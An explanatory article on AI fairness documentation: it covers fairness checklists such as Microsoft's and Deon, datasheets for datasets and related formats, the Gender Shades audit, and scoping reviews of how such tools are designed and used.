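# Fairness checklists, datasheets and dataset provenance: what they are for and whether practitioners use them

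## Why documents about data and process are expected to make AI fairer

Fairness checklists, datasheets for datasets and provenance records are documents that people write while building artificial intelligence (AI) systems, in the hope of catching unfair results before release. A fairness checklist is a list of actions or prompts, ordered by stage of development. A datasheet is a set of written answers to questions about why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others should use it. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, under what terms, and what has been done to it since. The intended users are practitioners, meaning anyone who designs, builds, manages or deploys AI systems as part of their job.

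In Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio and colleagues distinguish five types of fairness-related harm, meaning harm that falls unequally on groups of people. A system can allocate opportunities, resources or information unfairly, as when hiring software favours applicants of one gender. It can work less well for some people than for others. It can reinforce a stereotype, for instance by captioning photographs of female doctors as nurses. It can produce derogatory or offensive output about a group. It can also over- or underrepresent a group, as when an image search for "CEO" returns mostly white men. One system can cause several of these harms at once.

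Madaio and colleagues trace these harms to three sources: societal bias in the datasets, societal bias in the development team's decisions, and system features that reflect no bias but still harm particular people after launch. Datasheets and provenance records mainly address the first. A checklist also covers the team's decisions.

### How skewed data leads to worse results

Most AI systems learn from examples. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its average error on a dataset, so each group counts in proportion to its size. If a group supplies 5% of the examples, even a large error on that group barely changes the average, and training does little to correct it. The model also has fewer examples from which to learn what is distinctive about the group. Developers usually judge a model on a separate test dataset, called a benchmark. If the benchmark has the same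 skew, errors on the group barely affect the score either, so developers can miss them.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known case. It tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled the people in two existing benchmarks by skin type, using dermatologists' six-point scale. People with lighter skin made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. In April and May 2017 they used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates were as follows.

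| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The error rates in the "everyone" column look acceptable, and a company could have quoted them in good faith. Microsoft's 6.3% is the average of its four group rates, weighted by each group's share of the photographs. If those rates were weighted by the make-up of IJB-A, the same software's overall error would be about 2.2%.

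To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments could explain the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

None of the three companies described its training data, so the usual explanation, that the products failed on darker-skinned women because the training data included too few of them, is an inference. It is plausible, and a later experiment on a different kind of image supports it. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a model to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays, and varied the share of female patients in the training set from 0% to 100% in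 steps of 25 percentage points. They kept the size of the set and the number of cases of each disease constant, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data. Accuracy dropped for whichever gender was missing. Even when a gender made up a quarter of the training data, the model did significantly worse on it than a model trained on a balanced set. The model trained on the balanced set did about as well on each gender as one trained only on that gender. The result held in a second X-ray collection and with two other model designs.

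Raji and Buolamwini tested the three face-analysis products again in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates had fallen most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, did much worse, with error rates on darker-skinned women as high as 31%. An article in Communications of the ACM concluded that the re-audit showed companies could reduce the bias but did not prove that the first audit had made them do it.

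The improvement may also have been narrow. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji and colleagues found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which both had faced public audits. Singal reported in September 2026 that gaps in the related task of face recognition persisted in the latest tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

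Advocates of dataset documentation often cite *Gender Shades*, with some reason, since a written description of the training data would have let outsiders check the suspected cause. But any pressure the companies felt came from a public test of their products, not from any document about data.

### Where practitioners look first

The case for documenting data is stronger because practitioners often address unfairness by changing the data. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed a broader group of 267. Most interviewees said their teams regarded training data, rather than the model, as the most important place to intervene. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common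 remedy. Academic research on fairness, by contrast, long took the dataset as fixed and looked for algorithms that would correct for it.

That 73% represents only about 40 people, because just 21% of respondents had tried to fix anything. Practitioners also disagreed about when to turn to new data. One developer of image-captioning software called it a last resort because of its cost, while a product manager on another captioning team called it the default starting point. Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had drawn bad press, and they acknowledge that their interviewees may have cared about fairness more than most.

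Even so, these teams had few procedures for handling the data they considered so important. A data scientist described the policy on new data as "If it is available to us, we ingest it." Of the 65% of survey respondents whose teams had some control over data collection, 58% said they considered fairness at that stage, which is a little over a third of the whole sample. Many teams learned of serious problems only from customer complaints or the news. Several practitioners wanted the kind of help that checklists and datasheets are meant to provide. One manager said his field had a sort of checklist for accuracy but nothing comparable for fairness. An engineer wanted better communication between the people who collect data and the people who build models with it. About half of the respondents who answered a question on tools for that purpose rated them very or extremely useful.

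### What each document supplies

Checklists are meant to keep people from forgetting steps. By the late 2010s companies and governments had published dozens of statements of AI principles, but practitioners had trouble turning a commitment to "fairness" into daily work. A checklist breaks the commitment into specific actions and ties them to existing points in a project, such as a design review or a launch meeting. Pilots had used checklists for decades, and surgeons had adopted them more recently. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, are wary of the comparison because fairness seldom comes down to known technical steps that one person can tick off. They think the most useful effect of a checklist may be to start a conversation that would otherwise not have happened. They warn in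 their own checklist that completing it "will not guarantee fairness."

Datasheets are meant to address the problem of undocumented data. The people who make a dataset (dataset creators) often don't know the people who later train or test a model on it (dataset consumers), and they tend not to pass on what they know about its gaps. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet should help consumers choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it, and should make creators think about the data while they can still collect it differently. The paper acknowledges that creators cannot foresee every use and often lack the demographic labels that would reveal a skew. Shorter formats have since appeared,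 including the dataset card, a page published alongside a dataset, and the model card, its equivalent for a trained model.

Provenance records help when developers do not know where their data came from. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly from the metal tokens that each hospital placed on its scans. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, so the tokens helped the model predict pneumonia in the training data but would not help at other hospitals. A developer could not discover this from a single image, but might from a record of which hospital supplied which scans. Provenance also matters for permission. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, point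 out that a team can train a model on data collected without consent and discover only afterwards that company policy forbids its use. Database researchers had studied provenance extensively before 2018, but Gebru and colleagues observed that people in machine learning rarely discussed it.

### From a document to a fairer system

A datasheet or similar document makes a model fairer only if someone writes it, the content is accurate, someone else reads it, that reader notices a problem, the reader has the power to act, and the action works. Modest failure rates at each of these six steps compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, about one document in four would lead to a fairer system (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). The 80% figure is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real rates.

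Different kinds of study can test different links.

| Link | One way it fails | Studies that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes the document | Questions stay blank under deadline pressure | Audits that count published documents and their empty sections |
| The document is accurate | The writer copies text from another project | Checks of the document against the dataset itself |
| Someone reads it | Colleagues skim it and ask in a meeting instead | Interviews, workplace observation, usage records |
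| The reader notices a problem | The reader sees a fact about the data but no harm | Experiments that give the document to some participants and withhold it from others |
| The reader has the power to act | Managers have already fixed the data and the launch date | Interviews, workplace studies, case reports |
| The action works | The fix fails, or harms another group | Tests of the system, group by group, before and after |

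An audit of a thousand dataset cards can show that most lack a section on bias, but not whether anyone read the cards. Interviews can cover whether people read a document and acted on it, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In an experiment, the researcher knows who saw the document, but participants do not have to ship a product or persuade a manager. Where a law or an employer makes a document compulsory, comparing results before and after can test the whole chain at once, from the writing of the document to its effect on fairness, provided that little else changed at the same time.

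The last two links, the power to act and whether the action works, usually get less attention than they deserve. Holstein and colleagues found that only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or a great deal, and 36% said none at all. Most interviewees got no reward for fairness work and often did it on their own time. One team's captioning software kept labelling female doctors as nurses, and the developers traced the error to imbalances in the training data, as a good datasheet should help people do. They then fixed it by having the software output "healthcare professional" instead of either "doctor" or "nurse", without changing the data. Other interviewees described fixes that backfired, such as blocking certain outputs, which harmed the users whose requests were blocked.

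Documentation can also help without a separate reader, because the person who writes a datasheet or works through a checklist may notice a problem while doing so. Checklists rely almost entirely on this effect, and Gebru and colleagues hoped for it when they asked creators to read most of their questions before collecting any data. Audits of finished documents reveal little about this benefit, because a creator may fill a gap in the data and then write only a brief datasheet, while writing a long, polished one may have led to no changes. To detect the benefit, researchers have to watch the work or compare the dataset before and after.

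Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks, excluding fairness checklists, and 22 papers with evidence on the frameworks' use. They found several well-argued accounts of how documents could improve the way organisations govern AI, but limited evidence directly linking documents to better outcomes. Their classification of the evidence helps to explain this shortage. It has categories for trial runs in which someone fills in a framework to show that it can be done, laboratory studies of practitioners, studies in real workplaces, and studies of published documents, but none for studies that measure how the finished system treats people.

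## What a fairness checklist and a datasheet ask, item by item

Microsoft's fairness checklist and *Datasheets for Datasets* take quite different forms, although two Microsoft researchers, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, helped write both. The checklist suggests writing a datasheet as one way to complete one of its items.

### The six stages of the Microsoft checklist

The checklist by Madaio and colleagues has 25 numbered items, most with several parts, spread over six stages of a project. Each stage lists meetings where a team might work through its items. Practitioners helped revise the checklist in workshops, and Madaio and colleagues had asked them when their teams already paused to review their work. Many other ethics checklists group their items by principle, such as privacy or transparency, and leave the team to work out when each item matters.

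| Stage | A suggested moment | One of its items, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Meeting to approve the product | Consider whether the system should exist and, if so, whether it should use AI |
| Define | Design review | Decide what data the system needs, including how much from each demographic group |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussion | Test with diverse users, even if the system already meets its fairness criteria |
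| Build | Review before shipping | Ask affected groups, subject experts and colleagues for concerns about the production system |
| Launch | Final review before launch | Set up a process for deciding when to withdraw the system |
| Evolve | Regular product review | Watch for affected groups that the team did not anticipate |

The Envision stage has the broadest prompts. The team describes the system's purpose, the people it will affect and the benefits each group can expect, and then looks for possible harms. One prompt is about who will gain power from the system and who will lose it. Under another item, the team reports to its leadership any harms from sensitive or premature uses.

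In the Define stage, the team chooses its models, data and fairness criteria, the standards it will later use to judge whether the system is fair. It must also decide how to measure each criterion, who will do the judging, what test data they will need, and how far the system may fall short of each criterion.

The Prototype and Build stages have the same five headings: datasets, system, fairness criteria, user testing and outside input. The team works through them once for the prototype and again for the version it plans to release. If a dataset no longer matches what the team specified, the team is supposed to return to the Define stage. A system that meets all its fairness criteria still needs user testing, because the criteria cover only the harms that somebody thought of.

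The last two stages deal mostly with problems that appear after release. Before launch, the team compares its system with others on public benchmarks and sets up a channel for complaints. After launch, it monitors the fairness criteria and periodically revises the system to keep up with changes in social norms.

Most items that may uncover a harm end with an instruction to revise the plans or, if that is not possible, to write down why, make a contingency plan and consider stopping. The phrase "consider aborting development" occurs 12 times, and after launch the advice is to consider withdrawing the system or shutting it down. But a team that considers stopping, documents its reasons and carries on has still complied with the item.

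### Why the items say "scrutinize" and set no thresholds

The checklist's items begin with verbs such as "define", "scrutinize", "solicit" and "revise". Once a team has defined its datasets, for example, it has to scrutinize the definitions for each of the five types of fairness-related harm, and for trade-offs between groups. To answer properly, the team has to name some harms or explain why it found none, rather than just say "yes", although nothing prevents it from ticking the item without doing so. The checklist sets no limit on the gap in error rates between groups and no number of people from each group who should test a product.

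One reason for this wording is that no single definition of fairness suits every system. A threshold that made sense for a loan model might not suit a chatbot. Another reason is that teams could game numerical targets. Before seeing the checklist, some of the practitioners Madaio and colleagues consulted worried that it would contain such targets. A product manager said that an item about whether a team had met some number would become "easy to game, without making things more fair."

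The choice also reflects Madaio and colleagues' view that structural engineering is a better model for AI checklists than aviation or surgery. A structural engineer's checklist makes sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. Madaio and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on whether structural engineers' checklists work, so the case for the model rests on its plausibility.

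Because the checklist sets no thresholds, each team decides how far its system may deviate from its fairness criteria, and a team in a hurry can choose a loose limit. If it allows error rates to differ by 15 percentage points between groups, a system with a gap of 14 points passes. The checklist does ask the team to record its assumptions and consider whether it can justify them, which gives a sceptical colleague something specific to challenge. A fixed threshold would stop a lax team from setting its own loose limit, but it could also lead a careful team to stop improving the system as soon as it met the threshold.

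### Yes/no checklists and Deon

Most of the AI ethics checklists that Madaio and colleagues examined consist of yes/no questions. One question they quote begins, "Do you currently have a process to classify and assess potential risks". A company with a process that nobody follows could truthfully answer yes. Madaio and colleagues object that such questions make a decision with many competing considerations look like simple compliance.

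Deon has similar aims but keeps the yes/no form. It is a small program, described in DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, that adds an ethics checklist to a project. A single typed command creates the checklist as a file named ETHICS.md in the project folder. The program can also add the checklist to the end of a notebook, a document in which data scientists mix code, results and commentary. Anyone who opens the project can then see the checklist next to the code.

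The default list has 21 items in five sections: data collection, data storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. Besides fairness, it covers consent, security and the deletion of old data. The item closest to the subject of *Gender Shades* is whether the team has tested its results for fairness across affected groups, for instance by comparing error rates. Another is whether the team has considered ways to make such tests possible, such as recording people's race or gender. Recording these can conflict with the previous item on the list, which is about collecting less personal information, so the team has to balance the two.

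DrivenData says that it wants to provoke discussion among people acting in good faith, and that the list is too general to recommend specific actions. Teams can delete items, mark them as not applicable or supply their own list. A proposal to change the default list must include a published example of real, not hypothetical, harm that resulted from neglecting the principle. Deon's makers want much the same conversation as Microsoft's authors do. The main difference is that a team can more easily finish Deon's list without having that conversation, because a question like "Have we considered sources of bias?" can be answered in one word.

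Deon's advantage is convenience, at least for programmers. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, note that adapting Deon's checklist requires some skill with the command line or with GitHub, a site for sharing code. Product managers, lawyers and outside experts may lack that skill, and the Microsoft checklist was designed on the assumption that they will take part.

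### The seven sections of a datasheet

A datasheet is a set of questions answered in prose. The final version by Gebru and colleagues has 50 questions in seven sections that roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each section also ends with "Any other comments?"

| Section | Questions | A sample, paraphrased | What a dataset consumer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Who paid for the dataset? | Whose interests may have shaped it |
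| Composition | 15 | Does it identify groups, for example by age or gender, and how large is each? | Whom a model trained on it may serve badly |
| Collection process | 11 | Who gathered the data, and what did they earn? | How far to trust the collection, and whether it exploited anyone |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Did the creators keep the raw data? | Whether a different use is still possible |
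| Uses | 5 | For which tasks is the dataset unsuitable? | Which applications to avoid |
| Distribution | 6 | Have third parties imposed restrictions on the data? | Whether a planned product would break a licence |
| Maintenance | 7 | Will the creators correct errors, and how will they announce it? | Whether the copy in hand is out of date |

Some of the answers matter for reasons unrelated to fairness. For example, the preprocessing section should reveal whether the creators reduced each text to counts of each word, because nobody can use those counts to study word order. Nine of the questions apply only to data that relates to people, which Gebru and colleagues interpret broadly to include any text that a person wrote.

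The questions took about two years to reach this form. Gebru and colleagues first tried them on two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews, and then gave them to product teams at two large American technology companies. They dropped an early section on legal and ethical considerations and moved its questions to the relevant stages of the dataset's life, because product teams were more likely to answer them there. Lawyers advised against asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations, so the questions cover facts that help others judge whether the data is lawful, such as whether people consented and in what exact words.

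### Two aims, and why a datasheet is not a checklist

A datasheet is meant to help the dataset creator reflect and to inform the dataset consumer. Reflection depends on the creator reading the questions before gathering any data. The Microsoft checklist first mentions datasheets in the Prototype stage, when the team has already assembled some data, so a team that followed it to the letter could first open a datasheet when the data had become hard to change. The Define stage partly makes up for this by asking about data sources, consent and who collects the data.

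The two aims can also conflict, because private reflection benefits from candour, while writing for outsiders may give people reasons to be vague. In a draft from January 2020, Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal proprietary information, but they thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. They also do not want software to fill in datasheets automatically, because they want the process to prompt reflection. Others dispute this position.

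Microsoft's template for datasheets, also by Gebru and colleagues, says that the questions are "not intended to serve as a checklist", and the 2020 draft says nearly the same. The final paper omits this sentence but still explains that the questions are worded to discourage yes/no answers. A checklist is finished when the team has dealt with every item. Evasive answers can make a datasheet useless even if it covers every question, while one with gaps can still be useful. Gebru and colleagues said they did not know the answers to several questions in their own sample datasheet for the film reviews, which other researchers had collected.

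Many of the datasheet questions begin like yes/no questions ("Is there an erratum?") and then ask for a description "if so", so a creator who answers "no" has nothing more to write. The 2020 draft says that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains. Readers who cannot inspect the data themselves have to rely on whoever wrote the datasheet.

### Data statements, nutrition labels and data cards

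Several groups proposed their own formats at about the same time. The formats differ mainly in the kind of data they cover, their length and their intended readers.

Data statements describe language datasets. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) trace the idea in *Data Statements* to how social and medical researchers describe study participants. A data statement records who produced the language, in which dialect or variety, and who annotated it. These details affect fairness because an annotator who does not know a dialect may mark ordinary speech in it as rude or ungrammatical, and a model trained on those labels will learn the mistake. A datasheet includes questions about who collected the data and how much they were paid, but none specifically about the annotators' backgrounds.

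The data statement has grown from nine elements in 2018 to 17 in its third version. McMillan-Major and Bender, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), present this version as an aid to planning a dataset as well as documenting it. They recommend starting a draft before collecting any data and improving it through a mock interview, in which someone from outside the project asks a question about each element. They also want creators to publish the statement in the dataset's language, so that the people whose speech the dataset contains can read it, and to note where information is missing.

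Nutrition labels for datasets are modelled on the labels on food packaging. According to McMillan-Major and colleagues, the Data Nutrition Project's label gives experts and non-experts brief, standardised details about a dataset, and a later version adds intended uses. Julia Stoyanovich and Bill Howe separately proposed a label with almost the same name, in which software calculates the facts about a dataset or model. A short label is easier to read and compare than a datasheet, but has less room to explain why a dataset came out as it did.

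Google's Data Cards also summarise, but let readers go deeper. They are a particular template, unlike the dataset cards that people publish on platforms such as Hugging Face. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson describe developing them over two years, partly by writing 22 cards with 12 teams at the company. The template covers 31 themes, with questions at up to three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, the broadest question is whether the dataset contains any. The next is whether the creators collected each attribute on purpose. The most detailed is why they included it and how it might affect the dataset's use. Software can often answer the middle-level questions, which tend to concern counts and statistics. Teams struggled most with the most detailed questions, because they had to put into words things they knew but had never written down.

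Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams tended to copy a finished data card from a similar dataset, along with its errors and omissions, instead of starting with the blank template. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. In response, Google had reviewers rate each card on five qualities, such as its usefulness for deciding whether a dataset suits a task, and give evidence for every rating.

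All of these formats are for human readers. Croissant, a more recent format, records information about datasets in a form that software can read.

### An invented example: 10,000 images of skin

Suppose a company is training software to judge from a photograph whether a mole needs a doctor's attention. The figures below are invented. Of the company's 10,000 images, 400 (4%) show dark skin. The team sets aside a tenth of the images for testing and keeps the same share of dark skin, so 40 of the 1,000 test images show dark skin. The software gets 8 of those 40 wrong, an error rate of 20%.

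That figure is much less certain than it looks. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Images tested | Measured error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 12.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 20% | 2.5 percentage points |

So the true error rate on dark skin could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. The formula is rough for so few images, but Wilson's more careful formula gives a range nearly as wide, from 10.5% to 34.8%.

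Suppose the software gets 120 of the 960 images of lighter skin wrong, or 12.5%. Its error rate seems to be 7.5 points higher on dark skin, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12.6 points. The results are therefore consistent with anything from 5 points better on dark skin to 20 points worse. The overall error rate of 12.8% would not reveal a problem.

A reader could find the weakness by combining two answers in the composition section of a datasheet. One covers which subpopulations the dataset identifies and how they are distributed, and a full answer would include that 4% of the images show dark skin. The other covers recommended splits between training and testing, and would include that a tenth of the images are held out. With the total number of images, the reader can calculate that the test set has 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 40 images showing dark skin. None of the 50 questions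 asks for that number directly, so the reader has to think of multiplying and know that 40 is too few.

The 4% will appear only if somebody recorded skin tone. If nobody did, the creator can truthfully write that the dataset identifies no subpopulations. The creator can still mention the gap when answering a later question, on whether anything about the dataset's composition could lead to unfair treatment, but only if they already suspect it.

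Item 2.2.a of the Microsoft checklist should lead the team to collect more images. The item, part of the Define stage, covers how much data the system needs, including how much from each demographic group. It suggests collecting extra data from the smaller groups without overburdening them. To reduce the margin of error on dark skin to 5 percentage points at the same error rate, the team would need about 246 test images of dark skin, 206 more than it has. If it kept collecting images in the old proportions, it would have to add 5,150 to the test set to get those 206. Seeking out dark-skinned volunteers would reduce the number to 206, plus any more the team wanted for training.

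The team can improve the measurement without new images by training the software ten times, holding out a different tenth of the images each time. Each of the 400 images of dark skin then serves once as a test image, and the margin drops to about 4 points. But the software still has only 360 images of dark skin to learn from in each round, so this helps the team see a problem more than fix it.

If the team has already collected its data, it may have to return to the Define stage under item 3.1.a because the dataset no longer matches its definition. The team can detect that mismatch only if the definition included a number. If it specified only "a diverse range of skin tones", the team can't tell whether the data falls short. Item 2.3.a, on fairness criteria, might also help, since it covers which datasets the team will need to assess the criteria. A team that had decided to tolerate a gap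 of at most 5 points could work out that 40 images would be too few to detect one.

With Deon, the same team could truthfully answer that it had compared error rates across groups. Another default item mentions imbalanced classes as a possible source of bias, which might lead the team to notice the 4%. But whether a test set is large enough is a statistical question, and DrivenData deliberately leaves out items that are purely statistical good practice.

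Neither the datasheet nor the checklist can make the company pay for more photographs. The datasheet is complete once it reports the 4%. The checklist allows the team to write that images of dark skin were too expensive, add a plan to collect some next year, and launch after considering whether to stop. Neither document requires a margin of error beside the 20% or ensures that the person who controls the budget reads it.

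## Reviews of the tools: how many exist and who helped design them

In *From Reflection to Repair*, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) counted 51 published tools for documenting datasets. Their paper is a scoping review, which maps what a field has produced without grading the quality of each study.

In February 2025, the reviewers searched academic databases, two AI conferences and Google for English-language work on subjects such as dataset transparency and provenance. After removing duplicates, they had 1,582 items. They rejected 1,408 based on the title and abstract, read the other 174 in full and kept 59. Three reviewers practised the selection on random samples of 20 items. Their agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.54 to 1.0, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reviewer then screened the remaining items alone.

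Eight of the 59 publications study existing tools. The other 51 each propose or extend one.

| Type | What it is | Tools | Reported an evaluation | Had features for integration with other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Guidelines on what to record, sometimes worded as questions | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Application | Software that helps to produce the documentation | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Datasheet | A set of questions | 13 | 4 | 2 |
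| Markup format | A format that software can read | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Schema | Metadata combined with questions | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toolkit | Reusable templates or exercises | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 51 | 12 | 13 |

Of the 51 tools, 31 appeared between 2022 and 2024, including 13 in 2024. People fill in 25 of the 51 by hand, 17 are partly automated, and 9 are fully automated.

The total of 51 entries somewhat overstates how many different tools there are to choose from. Data statements account for three entries, and the Dataset Nutrition Label, IBM's FactSheets and Croissant for two each. Counting each of these families once leaves 46. A few of the others, such as a format for recording how ecologists processed their data, have little to do with fairness.

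### Who had a say in the design

For 30 of the 51 tools, the creators did not mention engaging stakeholders, such as future users or policymakers, in the design. They discussed it for the other 21, but involved stakeholders in only 10 and incorporated the feedback in only two. Academics helped write 46 of the 59 publications, and 31 had only academic authors.

The figure of two may be too low. Datasheets and Google's Data Cards were both developed partly with company teams, and a toolkit for language datasets drew on Deaf and Indigenous communities, which would make three. It is also unclear exactly what a tool had to do to qualify, because one caption in the review describes the last step differently, as offering concrete features or guidance for integration. The figure of 30 is more reliable, although some creators may have consulted people without writing about it.

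### Reflection, scrutiny and repair

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues also analysed the assumptions behind the tools and identified four patterns that they think hold back adoption. One is that the tools' creators don't agree on the value of documentation. Nearly all promise transparency and accountability, but they expect to achieve these in three different ways.

Some tools, including *Datasheets for Datasets* and CrowdWorkSheets, are meant to get dataset creators to reflect. CrowdWorkSheets prompts them to consider how much an annotator's identity and experience might affect the labels.

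Other tools are meant to help dataset users scrutinize the data. The Dataset Nutrition Label shows them missing values, summary statistics and correlations, including possible proxies, such as a postal code that indicates a person's race. A user who spots a problem can fix the dataset or choose another.

A third group wants to repair badly kept collections of data. Hutchinson and colleagues argue for careful record-keeping throughout a dataset's life, but most of the others prefer quicker repairs after a dataset has been made. For example, a Google system called Goods gathers information about the company's datasets without interrupting the people who made them.

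These purposes conflict most clearly over automation. If software fills in the documentation, a consumer may get the facts sooner and a messy archive becomes easier to search, but the creator no longer has to think about the answers. Shortening a document can also reduce reflection. Fabris and colleagues condensed the datasheet into a lighter format for documenting existing datasets and dropped the questions meant to make creators reflect. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues criticize them for not discussing what was lost.

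The disagreement also makes the tools hard to compare. Filling in a datasheet may make someone think even if nobody reads the result, whereas a nutrition label fails if nobody reads it. In all three groups, creators typically launched their tools without evidence that the tools achieved their purpose.

### Context, labour and integration

Creators also tend to design tools without a particular setting in mind. IBM's FactSheets, for example, are modelled on suppliers' declarations that a product meets a standard. IBM's researchers acknowledged that different industries and regulators would need different information, but largely left users to work out what that was. The review contrasts FactSheets with Artsheets, a version of the datasheet for art collections, which has questions specific to that field and more detailed guidance on answering them.

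Creators also tend to overlook how much work their tools require. To answer the datasheet question about data collectors' pay, a data scientist may need personnel files or a contractor's records that they have no right to open. Even someone with access may find that nobody kept the figures, and automation can't recover them.

The last pattern is that creators leave integration for later. DescribeML is a plug-in for a popular code editor, and its makers say that installing it means finding the plug-in, downloading it and switching it on. Even if installation is that simple, a company still has to decide who should write the description and when in a project a manager should expect to see it. Many creators hoped that enthusiastic users would solve such problems.

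Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues drew these patterns from what the tools' creators published, often when a tool was new. They did not interview practitioners. Some tools, including data statements, improved later.

### The user that toolkit designers imagine

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined a wider range of tools and asked who the designers expected to use them. In mid-2021 they searched Google as a practitioner might, for phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit", and also drew on earlier research. From 57 candidates they chose 27 that differed from one another and showed some sign of use, including the checklist program Deon. Technology companies helped make 16 of the 27.

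Most of these designers imagine their user as a technical worker with the power to change the system. DrivenData, for example, aims Deon at developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". Wong and colleagues point out that developers often lack such influence, because managers set the priorities and colleagues may discourage dissent. A tool designed on the assumption that teams will talk things over and agree gives little help to a developer whose team disagrees with her.

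Many of the toolkits recommend involving other people, but say little about how. Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit suggests doing one exercise with developers, designers and business decision-makers, but doesn't list the people the product might harm. Google describes model cards as being for both experts and non-experts, but doesn't explain how a team should find the non-experts or what they could do if they objected. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is a rare exception because it gives community groups questions to ask officials and vendors.

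Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits support the non-technical parts of ethics work, help users engage people without technical training, and treat ethics as a problem for collective action. Support for collective action could include advice on forming a union or organising a walkout. Only one toolkit in their sample offered resources for workplace organising, and a company is unlikely to include such resources in a toolkit it writes for its own staff.

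### Where fairness checklists fit

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, sorted 226 responsible-AI tools of many kinds, including checklists, by the project stage and role that each one addressed. They found that the creators of 82 tools (36%) had validated them in some way.

Of those 82 tools, 64 addressed developers, 15 addressed an organisation's leaders, and only eight addressed the communities that a system might affect. Fourteen covered the earliest stage, in which an organisation decides whether the system is worth building. Microsoft's fairness checklist and the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework for auditors were the only validated tools that covered every stage.

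That is a point in favour of the checklist's design, but Kuehnert and colleagues set a low standard for "validated". They accepted a hypothetical case study as well as software tests and real pilots, so a tool could count as validated without anyone having used it on a product.

Another limitation is that most AI ethics tools were meant for internal rather than external verification, according to an analysis by Ayling and Chapman cited in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025).

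### Counting tools and counting users

Reviews of tools can show which tools exist, whom they were designed for and whether the designers reported any tests, but not how many practitioners use them. For *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) wanted to choose widely adopted tools, but there were no public figures on users. They looked instead for indirect signs of use, such as more than 20 citations or more than 40 copies of the code on GitHub. Even by these generous standards, they found no evidence of use for seven of the 27 tools they selected.

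Berman and colleagues then examined 37 publications about those 27 tools. Most evaluations were small, took place in a laboratory and tested usability, meaning how easily people could work with the tool. Few tested effectiveness, meaning whether the tool changed how people develop AI. A datasheet template could do well on a usability test because teams find it clear and quick to complete, yet have no effect on the models they train.

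A review of studies of practitioners is more informative about whether the tools are used. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) analysed 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, many participants had never used or even heard of the tools researchers showed them, while in more recent ones many were already using such tools and adapting them to their own work. The review also reports growing adoption of datasheets, model cards and similar documents. Yet more than 100 of the 161 papers describe tools as too abstract for the work at hand.

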